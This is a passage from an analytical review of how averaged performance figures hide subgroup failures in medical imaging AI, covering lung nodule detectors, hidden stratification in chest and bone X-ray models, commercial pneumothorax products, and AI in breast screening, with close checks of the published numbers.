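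The way Duke built its list may also have made its low-risk nodules look easy to detect. *The Duke Lung Cancer Screening (DLCS) Dataset* (Wang, Tushar and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation as semi-automated. According to *Duke Lung Nodule Dataset 2024*, a detector trained on LUNA16 first proposed candidates. A medical student and a chest radiologist then accepted those that matched a nodule in the radiology report and added others by hand. To add a nodule the software had missed, someone had to locate it from the written description, which is easier for a suspicious 12 mm nodule than for one of several 4 mm spots. The low-risk part of the list may therefore lean towards nodules that LUNA16-trained software finds easily, and the LUNA16-trained detector did find 321 of the 324 in category 2.

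Tri-Reader's miss rates for cancers are consistent across the two sets, at 8.7% for Duke (interval 4–18%) and 5.8% for China. The clear difference is in benign nodules, of which it missed 6.0% at Duke and 15.2% in China. Whether a detector appears better at finding cancers or benign nodules therefore depends on which benign nodules the test set contains.

### Do LUNA16-trained detectors miss large nodules?

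The breakdown by size is the most surprising. On the private Duke set, the LUNA16-trained detector had a CPM of 0.53 overall but only 0.35 on nodules of 10 mm or more, which people usually find easiest to see.

This weakness is partly real. When detections at any confidence are counted, the detector found 401 of 413 nodules under 6 mm (97%) and 144 of 150 from 6 to 10 mm (96%), but only 72 of 88 larger ones (82%). These larger nodules made up 14% of all nodules but 47% of the misses. The 13 nodules that only this detector missed averaged 14.6 mm across. Tri-Reader found 78 of the 88 larger nodules, and the nodules that only it missed averaged 6.6 mm.

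The likely cause is the training data. *Lung nodule detection using a multi-scale convolutional neural network* gives the average diameter of a LUNA16 nodule as 8.3 mm, and LIDC-IDRI defines nodules as no larger than 30 mm. A detector trained on LUNA16 therefore learns from few large nodules and no masses. The effect also appears on other scans. The February 2026 revision of *Reproducible Benchmarking for Lung Nodule Detection and Malignancy Classification* (Tushar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. At two false positives per scan, the LUNA16-trained detector had a sensitivity of 0.64 and the Duke-trained one 0.72.

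The CPM of 0.35 exaggerates the weakness, though. Tushar and Lo drew the FROC curve for large nodules from only the 74 scans that contain one. If the reference standard for that curve lists only large nodules, a correct mark on a smaller nodule in the same scan counts as a false positive. At half a false positive per scan, 74 scans allow 37 false positives. If half of those scans also contained one small nodule that the detector marked confidently, these correct marks would account for all 37.

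Readers can use the published averages to check whether this happened. The overall CPM should be close to the weighted mean of the size-specific CPMs, but if marks on other nodules counted as false positives, that mean would be lower than the overall CPM. The gap should disappear where each scan has only one nodule.

| Test set | Nodules per scan | LUNA16-trained: overall CPM | LUNA16-trained: weighted mean of size groups | Tri-Reader: overall CPM | Tri-Reader: weighted mean of size groups |
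|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, public | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Duke, private | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| LNDb | 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| IMD-CT | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gap appears in the three sets with several nodules per scan but not in the Chinese set. This pattern is strong evidence that the size-specific figures count correct marks as errors. The figures for large nodules are probably distorted most, because small nodules outnumber large ones and often appear in the same scan.

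The Chinese set is therefore the best place to look for a real size effect. There the LUNA16-trained detector found 92.6% of nodules from 10 to 20 mm at any confidence and 92.3% of those of 20 mm or more. But its CPM was 0.71 for the smaller group and 0.59 for the larger, and its sensitivity at one false positive per scan fell from 77% to 59%, while Tri-Reader's was 82% and 81%. The LUNA16-trained detector marked most of the largest nodules but gave many of them low scores, so a threshold fit for clinical use would remove them. A table of nodules found at any confidence would not have shown this weakness, though at Duke such a table was more reliable.

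The CPMs in the private Duke table also don't match its sensitivities. In the other tables, the CPM equals the mean of the seven sensitivities beside it. Here, the seven sensitivities for the LUNA16-trained detector average 0.50 on large nodules and 0.66 overall, but the listed CPMs are 0.35 and 0.53. Tushar and Lo's text disagrees with the table too. It gives Tri-Reader's sensitivity on nodules under 6 mm as 0.53 at one false positive per scan, while the table lists 0.86 at that rate and 0.53 at half a false positive per scan. The LUNA16-trained detector's gap between large nodules and the whole set is similar whether calculated from the CPMs (0.18) or the averaged sensitivities (0.16), but the counts of found nodules are safer to quote than the CPMs.

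Tri-Reader's listed sensitivities are also distorted at high false-positive rates. On the Chinese scans, its listed sensitivity at eight false positives per scan is 100%, although it found only 92% of the nodules at any confidence threshold. Its marks include only about 5.8 false positives per scan, so its curve never reaches eight, and the table evidently lists 100% in place of the missing value. Entering 92% instead would lower its CPM from 0.73 to 0.72. For nodules from 10 to 20 mm, where the curve stops just short of four false positives per scan, a similar correction would lower it from 0.76 to 0.74. The same thing happened with the large Portuguese nodules, where the table lists 100% sensitivity at eight false positives per scan but only 35 of 38 nodules found. Tushar and Lo, however, write that Tri-Reader missed only one.

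At the other end of the curve, small groups make sensitivity estimates imprecise. Only 31 Portuguese scans contain a nodule of 10 mm or more, so one false positive for every eight scans means about four false positives. Tri-Reader's sensitivity there was 18%, with an interval from 3% to 63%. One remedy is to ignore marks on nodules of other sizes, as LUNA16 does for disputed lesions. A simpler one is to set a single threshold on the full set of scans and count the nodules detected in each size group.

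## Collapsed lungs and hip fractures: failures in groups nobody had labelled

Tushar and Lo could split Tri-Reader's results because each nodule had a recorded size, rating or diagnosis. Many medical datasets record much less. If the only labels on a set of X-rays are "normal" and "abnormal", software can fail on one kind of abnormality without any table showing it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

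Most of the software in this section gives each X-ray a single score instead of marking lesions, so its main reported result is usually an AUC.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a reproduction of a well-known model trained on ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which cases in the test set had a drain, and about 80% of the pneumothoraces did.

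The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain are already being treated and have little to gain from an alarm. The model was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

The published figures do not quite fit together. If both groups were compared with the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted mean of their AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The published overall AUC of 0.87 would fit a drain share of about 60%. Either the share was lower than 80% or the two groups had different comparison images. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large in either case.

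The obvious explanation is that the model had learned to treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the gap may also be wider because untreated pneumothoraces are often small and commonly missed by radiologists too. They did not test the model on the same X-rays with the drains erased, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Three ways to find a hidden group

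The radiologist found the drain problem by error auditing, looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern. An auditor does not have to guess the pattern in advance, and only has to label the groups that look worrying. But the method depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and an auditor can easily miss a rare group on which the model nearly always fails, because it contributes only a handful of errors.

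A more systematic method is schema completion, in which an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test images by subgroup. A professional body could agree on the list so that every developer reported the same groups. But this method can find failures only in subgroups that the expert thought to list. Labelling every combination of disease, patient and image type is also impractical, and new treatments can make a list out of date.

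The third method leaves the search to an algorithm. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns each image into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for images it treats as similar. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax, and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort them by these numbers into two, three, four or five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two whose error rates differed most, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose clusters lay furthest apart.

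On the pneumothorax images, only 17% of the cluster with more errors had chest drains, compared with 84% of the cluster with fewer. A person comparing the two could well have spotted the difference. Clustering failed on a set of bone X-rays, where 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other had metal implants. It can separate only groups that the network represents differently, and someone still has to look at the clusters and work out what the images in each have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested it only where they already knew which groups to look for.

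*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) later used clusters to estimate how badly a model does on its worst subgroup. On average, the estimate closed more than half the gap between the overall result and the true worst one. For a model that is 90% accurate overall and 60% accurate on its worst subgroup, a typical estimate would be below 75%. The method then retrains the model to do better on its weak clusters. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applies automatic subgroup discovery to checking medical image models. It reports that this can expose real performance gaps, but that validating the discovered groups is still challenging.

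### Hip fractures and worn joints

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used schema completion to study a hip fracture model trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The model had an AUC of 0.994 for finding fractures on pelvic X-rays, close to the maximum of 1. A radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and by how far the broken ends had moved apart.

| Fracture type | Number | Sensitivity |
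|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| *By location* | | |
| Subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical (across the neck of the bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (below the neck) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subtrochanteric (top of the shaft) | 29 | 95.7% |
| *By displacement* | | |
| Subtle (little or none) | 38 | 90.0% |
| Mild | 185 | 98.3% |
| Moderate | 192 | 100% |
| Severe | 228 | 99.6% |

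Sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle and cervical fractures than overall (p < 0.01). The model missed about one in ten subtle fractures, compared with one in fifty of all fractures.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, and the differences in AUC between the groups were not statistically significant. If the model found 34 of the 38 subtle fractures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 76–96%. Some of the percentages can't come from the counts beside them. For example, no whole number of detected fractures out of 81 gives 91.1%, so the test may have used fewer fractures than the table lists.

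The other bone dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders that radiologists had marked normal or abnormal in their ordinary work. A radiologist later relabelled some of the X-rays by type of abnormality.

| Type of abnormality | Share of abnormal images | Share that the original labels called abnormal | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal implants | 11% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Fractures | 30% | 92% | not given |
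| Degenerative joint disease (wear) | 43% | 60% | 0.76 |

The overall AUC was 0.91. The model performed worst on the largest group, so hidden failures can be common. The original radiologists had reported 40% of the worn joints as normal, presumably because wear is so common that they often did not bother to mention it. A model trained on those labels would learn to classify worn joints as normal too.

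Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not think this failure matters much to patients, because joint wear is rarely urgent or unexpected. The gap in AUC between the best and worst groups was larger for MURA (0.22) than for pneumothorax (0.17), but only the pneumothorax gap put lives at risk, so a low figure for a subgroup needs medical interpretation.

### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four reasons why a model may do badly on a subgroup:

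- the subgroup is rare in the training data
- its labels are often wrong
- the signs that distinguish it are subtle
- it lacks a misleading cue that the model has come to rely on

They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the broad class it belonged to.

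They then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training photographs. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. In another test, they mislabelled a quarter of the mountain photographs. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, and accuracy on the broad class containing them fell from 87% to 82%.

The evidence for the other two causes comes from the medical datasets, where several causes usually act at once. Pneumothoraces without drains are less common in ChestX-ray14, are harder to see and lack the misleading cue. Rarity alone does not make a model fail on a group. Metal implants were the rarest of the three kinds of abnormality in MURA and had less accurate labels than fractures, but the model found them easily because metal is so bright on an X-ray.

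### An audit of the hip fracture model

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested the Adelaide hip fracture model much more fully, comparing it with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. It found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly classified 99.5% of the X-rays without one, better than any of the radiologists on both measures.

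The researchers scored the radiologists in a way that helped the model. Readers could answer that a fracture was likely but that further imaging was needed, and the main analysis counted that answer as negative. Counting those answers as positive raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985. The researchers justify the stricter rule by saying that a definite answer saves the patient a second scan and a delay before surgery.

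The model made ten errors, nine of them missed fractures. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that several of the patients had unusual bones. A search of the 400 X-rays found six such cases, with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, or a badly deformed hip joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

With only six patients, the 95% interval for that error rate runs from 19% to 81%. If errors fell at random, three or more of the ten errors would land in a given group of six patients about one time in 5,000. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues answer that an audit is meant to find possible dangers, not to prove them. Their result is a good reason to collect more X-rays of abnormal bones and test the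 model again, or to tell doctors not to rely on it for such patients.

The test also had only nine subtle fractures, too few to settle how well the model detects them. Its AUC on these was 0.964 and the radiologists' was 0.982, a difference that could easily be chance. This was the only displacement group in which the model did worse than the radiologists, and the one where help would be most useful. Oddly, the radiologists scored lower on severely displaced fractures (0.946) than on subtle ones.

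One of the model's misses was a plainly displaced fracture that a doctor would be unlikely to overlook, and no one could have predicted this miss from the subgroup results.

The audit's most serious finding was a drop in sensitivity at another hospital. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the threshold chosen in Adelaide gave a sensitivity of 75.0% (30 of 40 fractures), down from 95.5%. The model gave the Stanford fractures lower scores, so more of them fell below the threshold. The AUC was still 0.980 because it measures how well the model ranks the X-rays and doesn't depend on a threshold. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to raise sensitivity to 97.4%, and specificity then fell to 87.8%. They judged that the model would have been clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold.

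### A product without the drain problem

In a post on The Health Care Blog, a co-author of the 2020 paper warned that hidden stratification could harm patients even when regulators had approved the software. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested that concern on Annalise CXR, a commercial product made by the Australian company Annalise.ai. The software is designed to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, and its training labels included drains.

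The test set had 2,557 examinations, which three chest radiologists labelled with access to other scans and reports. The AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the dangerous kind in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. Seah and colleagues then calculated the AUC for four groups in which a possible cue was missing or the image was harder to read:

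| Group | Simple pneumothorax | Change from overall (95% interval) | Tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 0.981 | | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | +0.005 (−0.002 to +0.011) | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | +0.002 (−0.003 to +0.006) | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | −0.001 (−0.005 to +0.003) | 0.997 |
| Patient not upright | 0.968 | −0.013 (−0.030 to +0.001) | 0.995 |

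They treated a group as no worse than the whole if the interval ruled out a drop of more than 0.05. That margin is common in radiology, but it is generous for software this accurate. A drop from 0.981 to 0.931 would raise the chance of ranking a pair of X-rays wrongly from 1.9% to 6.9%. For tension pneumothorax, the margin would allow a rise from 0.3% to 5.3%.

Seven of the eight comparisons would still pass, however, if the margin were 0.01 instead of 0.05. The exception is simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright, where the data are compatible with a drop of 0.03. The product clearly does not share the drain problem of the ChestX-ray14 model, whose AUC in patients without drains was 0.10 below its overall AUC.

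Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels. As circumstantial evidence, they point out that body position, the only one of the four traits missing from those labels, had the largest drop. A simpler explanation is that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. The radiologists may also have missed some of the faintest ones in these patients and counted those cases as healthy, so the true drop could be larger.

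Seah and colleagues did not split the cases by the size of the pneumothorax, although radiologists most need help with the faint ones. They reported AUCs, so the analysis can't show whether sensitivity at the product's usual threshold differs between groups. The test data came from the same population as the training data, and only 49 cases were tension pneumothorax.

Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no interests. A company has an incentive to choose groups on which its product does well, but the drain group was the obvious one to test after the 2020 paper. An outside test also supports the overall figures. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that a related Annalise product found 94% of simple and 94.5% of tension pneumothoraces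 in a study of nearly 1,000 patients at four hospitals, carried out at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group.

### Small findings in commercial products

Plesner, Müller and colleagues made the missing comparison by size in *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (2023). They ran four products on the X-rays of 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the products came from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers. Two chest radiologists decided what each X-ray showed, and a third settled disagreements.

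The products' AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 for pneumothorax and from 0.94 to 0.97 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Their sensitivities varied far more, from 63% to 90% for pneumothorax and from 62% to 95% for effusion. Sensitivity for these two conditions was 81–100% when the findings were larger and 9–94% when they were small. For airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, sensitivity was 72–91% overall but only 33–61% when the shadow was vague.

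The range of 9–94% covers four products and two conditions, so it does not mean that every product was poor at small findings. The differences between small and large findings ranged from highly significant to none. A hospital therefore could not tell from a product's AUC whether its average hides a severe weakness.

Missing a small finding also matters more in some cases than in others. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, but it can grow, especially in a patient on a ventilator.

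Plesner and colleagues also found that false alarms for airspace disease were more common in a hidden group, X-rays with several findings. Specificity was 85–96% on X-rays with no findings or one, but 27–69% on those with four or more. Very ill patients tend to have several findings, so a hospital that tests a product mainly on healthy outpatients will underestimate its false alarms in intensive care. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), Plesner concluded that AI "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses."

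Later tests have found the same wide variation. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, a British group compared products approved for sale in Europe. Their sensitivities ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*.

In September 2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two unnamed products with CT scans of the same patients. One found 12 of 20 pneumothoraces. The other found 17 but raised about 24 false alarms for every correct one. The study excluded six more pneumothoraces because they were too small to see on the X-ray. If both products missed all six, their sensitivities against CT would be 46% and 65%.

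In that study, one product's sensitivity for pleural effusion was 72.3% on standard X-rays but 44.7% on those from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The other product's sensitivity was similar on both (85.6% and 82.6%).

Age can define a hidden group too. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* summarises a 2024 study by Shin of software designed for adults. In children, the software had AUCs of 0.973–0.996 across four conditions, but it found only half of the pneumothoraces in those aged two or under. Choosing new thresholds for children raised that only to 60%.

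An average can also understate how well software works for the patients who most need treatment. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* covers a test of a GE HealthCare product on 12,728 X-rays in Cleveland. The product's AUC for all pneumothoraces was 0.78, with a sensitivity of 60.4%. For pneumothoraces that needed a clinical response, Hall (2024), in *Study*, gives an AUC of 0.93. Most of the weakness was evidently in cases where a miss would have changed little.

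### When better models do worse on most of the images

All of these studies look for groups on which a single model or product performs poorly. Hospitals and developers also use averages to choose between models, and they usually assume that the model that performs best at one hospital will be among the best at another. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested that assumption in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

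They trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without, using images from four datasets, and tested every model on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across all of MIMIC-CXR, models that were more accurate on their home data were generally more accurate on the new data too, as is usually assumed. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

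Next they recorded which models had classified which new X-rays correctly, and used an algorithm called OODSelect to search for a set of X-rays, of a size chosen in advance, on which that correlation was as low as possible. They measured the final correlation on models left out of the search, so the result could not be a quirk of the models used to select the images.

On a set of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better at their home hospitals tended to do worse on these images. Random sets of X-rays kept the positive correlation, and sets of the most often misclassified X-rays had a correlation near zero, so image difficulty alone does not explain the effect. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to misleading cues that help at the home hospitals and hurt elsewhere, much as chest drains do.

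In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the group, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range covers seven tests, several of them not medical. The 6% comes from drawings and photographs of objects, and the 75% from the chest X-rays. For cancer on tissue slides, the figures were 25% and 40% at two hospitals.

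"Worst" is also stronger than the evidence. A correlation of −0.60 means that better models tended to do worse on the selected set, with many exceptions, but it doesn't measure how much worse. Suppose that, out of 100 X-rays, model A is right on 60 of the 77 in the selected set and 10 of the other 23, while model B is right on 59 and 16. Model B is better overall, by 75 to 70, and worse on the selected set by only one image. Because the better models were more accurate over the whole dataset, their average gain in accuracy on the remaining 23% must have been more than three times their average loss on the selected set.

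The selected X-rays are also hard to describe in medical terms. Abnormal findings were about as common among them as in the whole dataset. One category of disease of the lung's lining was somewhat more common (68% against 61%), and some patient groups made up a different share. But no feature identifies the set as clearly as a drain does, so a doctor could not easily tell whether the next patient belonged to it.

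The effect was weaker when the researchers chose the X-rays using one family of network designs and tested another family on them. It disappeared for general-purpose models that link images and text, which had no special training on the four home datasets. Those models' accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy on the home datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar.

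OODSelect needs hundreds or thousands of trained models to compare, so a hospital can't use it to check a single product. It is more useful to researchers who build test sets. They can run the search once and publish the selected images, as Salaudeen and colleagues did, so that developers can report results on those images alongside the overall average.

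## Breast screening: results by subtlety, cancer type and interval cancers

Women who attend breast screening return every few years, and pathologists examine tissue from most lesions that look suspicious. Researchers can therefore check software against confirmed cancers. They can also count the cancers that turn up after a normal mammogram, and this count doesn't depend on a reader's ratings.

### A database with three labels for each lesion

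The University of South Florida and its partners released the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM) in the late 1990s. It holds about 2,600 film mammography examinations, each with two views of both breasts, the woman's age and a rating of breast density, meaning how much of the breast is glandular tissue rather than fat. Radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and the files give three labels for each one:

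- subtlety, on the same 1-to-5 scale as the lung nodules
- a BI-RADS assessment, which is the American College of Radiology's scale: 0 (needs more images), 1 (negative), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer)
- pathology, benign or malignant, which comes from tissue except for some benign lesions that radiologists saw no reason to biopsy

Researchers can use DDSM to measure a detector's sensitivity to subtle cancers. LIDC-IDRI lacks pathology labels for most of its nodules, so they can usually measure only sensitivity to subtle nodules that radiologists thought looked like cancer. The subtlety rating is an opinion in both datasets, and the LIDC-IDRI radiologists' ratings often differed by about a point.

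An older study, *Breast Mass Detection in Digital Mammogram Based on Gestalt Psychology* (2018), split its DDSM results by breast density. Its mass-detection program worked better on the two less dense levels than on the two denser ones, and the same was true on MIAS, a smaller British collection. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as masses do, so it hides real masses and produces patches that the program wrongly marks as masses.

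Breast density is only a rough substitute for subtlety, because a cluster of bright calcium specks can be obvious in a dense breast and a faint mass can be hard to see in a fatty one. A detector that fails on faint lesions in both dense and fatty breasts could have similar results at every density level.

### DBT-DINO on cancers and benign lesions

Tomosynthesis takes X-rays of the breast from several angles and combines them into a stack of thin slices, called a volume, in which overlapping tissue hides less than in a standard mammogram. In *DBT-DINO*, Dorfner, Dorster and colleagues (2025) built a foundation model for these scans. A foundation model learns general features from huge numbers of unlabelled images before researchers adapt it to particular tasks. The team started from DINOv2, which Meta had trained on everyday pictures, and trained it further on more than 25 million slices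 from 27,990 patients at Mass General Brigham.

They then compared the two networks as lesion detectors. They attached a small detection module to each and trained only these modules on 197 annotated volumes from Duke University. The test set had 136 volumes.

| | DINOv2 | DBT-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity at 1 to 4 false positives per volume | 0.67 (0.60–0.74) | 0.62 (0.53–0.71) |
| Sensitivity at 1 false positive per volume | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) | 0.45 (0.35–0.58) |
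| Sensitivity at 4 false positives per volume | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) |
| Cancers found at 4 false positives per volume | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Benign lesions found at 4 false positives per volume | 72.9% | 65.5% |

DINOv2 has the better headline figure, but DBT-DINO found a larger share of the cancers, which Dorfner and colleagues present in their abstract as better performance on cancerous lesions. They give no intervals for the last two rows, but both cancer percentages fit a set of 66 cancers, of which DINOv2 found 51 and DBT-DINO found 52. On these approximate counts, DBT-DINO's advantage is one lesion, and the Wilson intervals are 66–86% for DINOv2 and 67–87% for DBT-DINO.

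The benign figures correspond to roughly 51 and 46 of 70 lesions, so at four false positives per volume, DINOv2's lead in overall sensitivity comes entirely from benign lesions. That lead may be due to chance, since McNemar's test, which compares two detectors using only the lesions that one found and the other missed, gave p = 0.60.

So the study doesn't show that either network is better at finding cancers, or lesions in general. If the true sensitivities for cancer were 77.3% and 78.8%, establishing the difference would take thousands of cancers. The study also doesn't show that the two networks are equally good, because with 66 cancers the true gap could be ten points in either direction.

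Separating cancers from benign lesions helps someone choosing between the two networks, because it removes the apparent reason to prefer DINOv2. But the separate results cover only the most lenient threshold, at which a woman with the usual four volumes would have about 16 false marks. The gap in overall sensitivity was wider at one false positive per volume, and the results for cancers and benign lesions could look different there. Both networks were also well behind the best entries in an earlier competition on the Duke scans, whose teams trained whole networks for detection and reached average sensitivities of 0.79 to 0.81.

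Ayatollahi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Breast Lesion Detection in Ultrafast DCE-MRI Using Deep Learning*, tested a breast MRI detector on 365 malignant and 207 benign lesions. At four false positives per normal breast, it found 90% of all lesions, 95% of the malignant ones (interval 93–98%) and 81% of the benign ones (75–87%). The intervals do not overlap, and the average understated how well the detector found cancers. This is partly because 59 of the benign lesions, which had never looked suspicious enough to biopsy, were smaller than the cancers and hard to tell from the background.

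Ayatollahi and colleagues use "sensitivity" for malignant lesions only and "detection rate" for all lesions. Dorfner and colleagues' average sensitivity includes both malignant and benign lesions, so 0.95 and 0.67 measure different things.

Studies also differ on whether marking a benign lesion counts as a success. Jailin, Milioni and colleagues (2022), in *Lesion detection in Contrast Enhanced Spectral Mammography*, a study from GE Healthcare, scored one detector three times. All lesions counted as correct detections the first time, only biopsied lesions the second, and only cancers the third. When only cancers counted, the detector found 95% of them at 0.61 false positives per breast. Most of its high-scoring false positives were benign lesions that a radiologist had also found suspicious enough to biopsy.

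### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. About three in ten breast cancers in a Swedish cohort were diagnosed between screenings, according to Karolinska Institutet (2025).

Counting interval cancers partly makes up for reference standards that leave out cancers the readers overlooked. Interval cancers are recorded after a tissue diagnosis, however the readers judged the mammogram, and their number per 1,000 women screened is a standard measure of how much a programme misses. Researchers have to wait until the next round is due to get that number, and they can compare it only between programmes with similar gaps between rounds, since a longer gap leaves more time for cancers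 to appear.

However, many interval cancers are not misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Some of those 82 cancers had probably grown since the mammogram, and others may have been present but invisible. Separating missed cancers from the rest again depends on raters' judgment, which may be biased because they know a cancer was later diagnosed.

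*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) used finer categories for 46 interval cancers. Reviewers judged that 8 were plain misses, 10 had shown small but significant signs, 9 vague signs and 19 no signs. An AI system marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

### Which cancers AI misses and readers catch

Screen-detected cancers are those the readers caught and interval cancers are those they didn't, so comparing an AI system's scores on the two groups shows where it and the readers differ. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* made this comparison using past examinations from ten Norwegian centres.

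If the programme had treated the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative, it would have greatly reduced its reading work and missed only 1.8% of the cancers that its radiologists found. But when the researchers let the system flag only 3% of examinations, which is closer to the rate at which doctors call women back, it missed 18.5% of those cancers.

The software would also have caught some cancers that radiologists missed. The tenth of examinations with the highest scores included 93% of the screen-detected cancers and 38% of the interval cancers. If three in ten cancers were interval cancers, as in the Swedish cohort, that tenth would include about 77% of all cancers (0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 38%). The AUC was 0.98 when only screen-detected cancers counted and 0.93 when interval cancers counted as well. Testing software only on cancers that radiologists found gives the higher figure.

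The 38% probably overstates how much the system would help doctors, because the Norwegian researchers did not check whether it had marked the right spot, and in the tomosynthesis review above it often hadn't.

A newer version of an AI product can improve on screen-detected cancers without improving on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial system. The share of screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had already found, with the highest possible score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with that score barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%).

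The Norwegian loss of 1.8% also applies only if no radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms. In most real programmes a radiologist would still read them, but perhaps less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, reports an experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. Sánchez treats this as weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the study was small and laboratory-style.

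### The MASAI trial

In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later developed interval cancers. Because the study was retrospective, it could not show how radiologists would have responded to what the software marked. Kristina Lång's group at Lund University began a randomised trial the same year, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI).

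Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44%.

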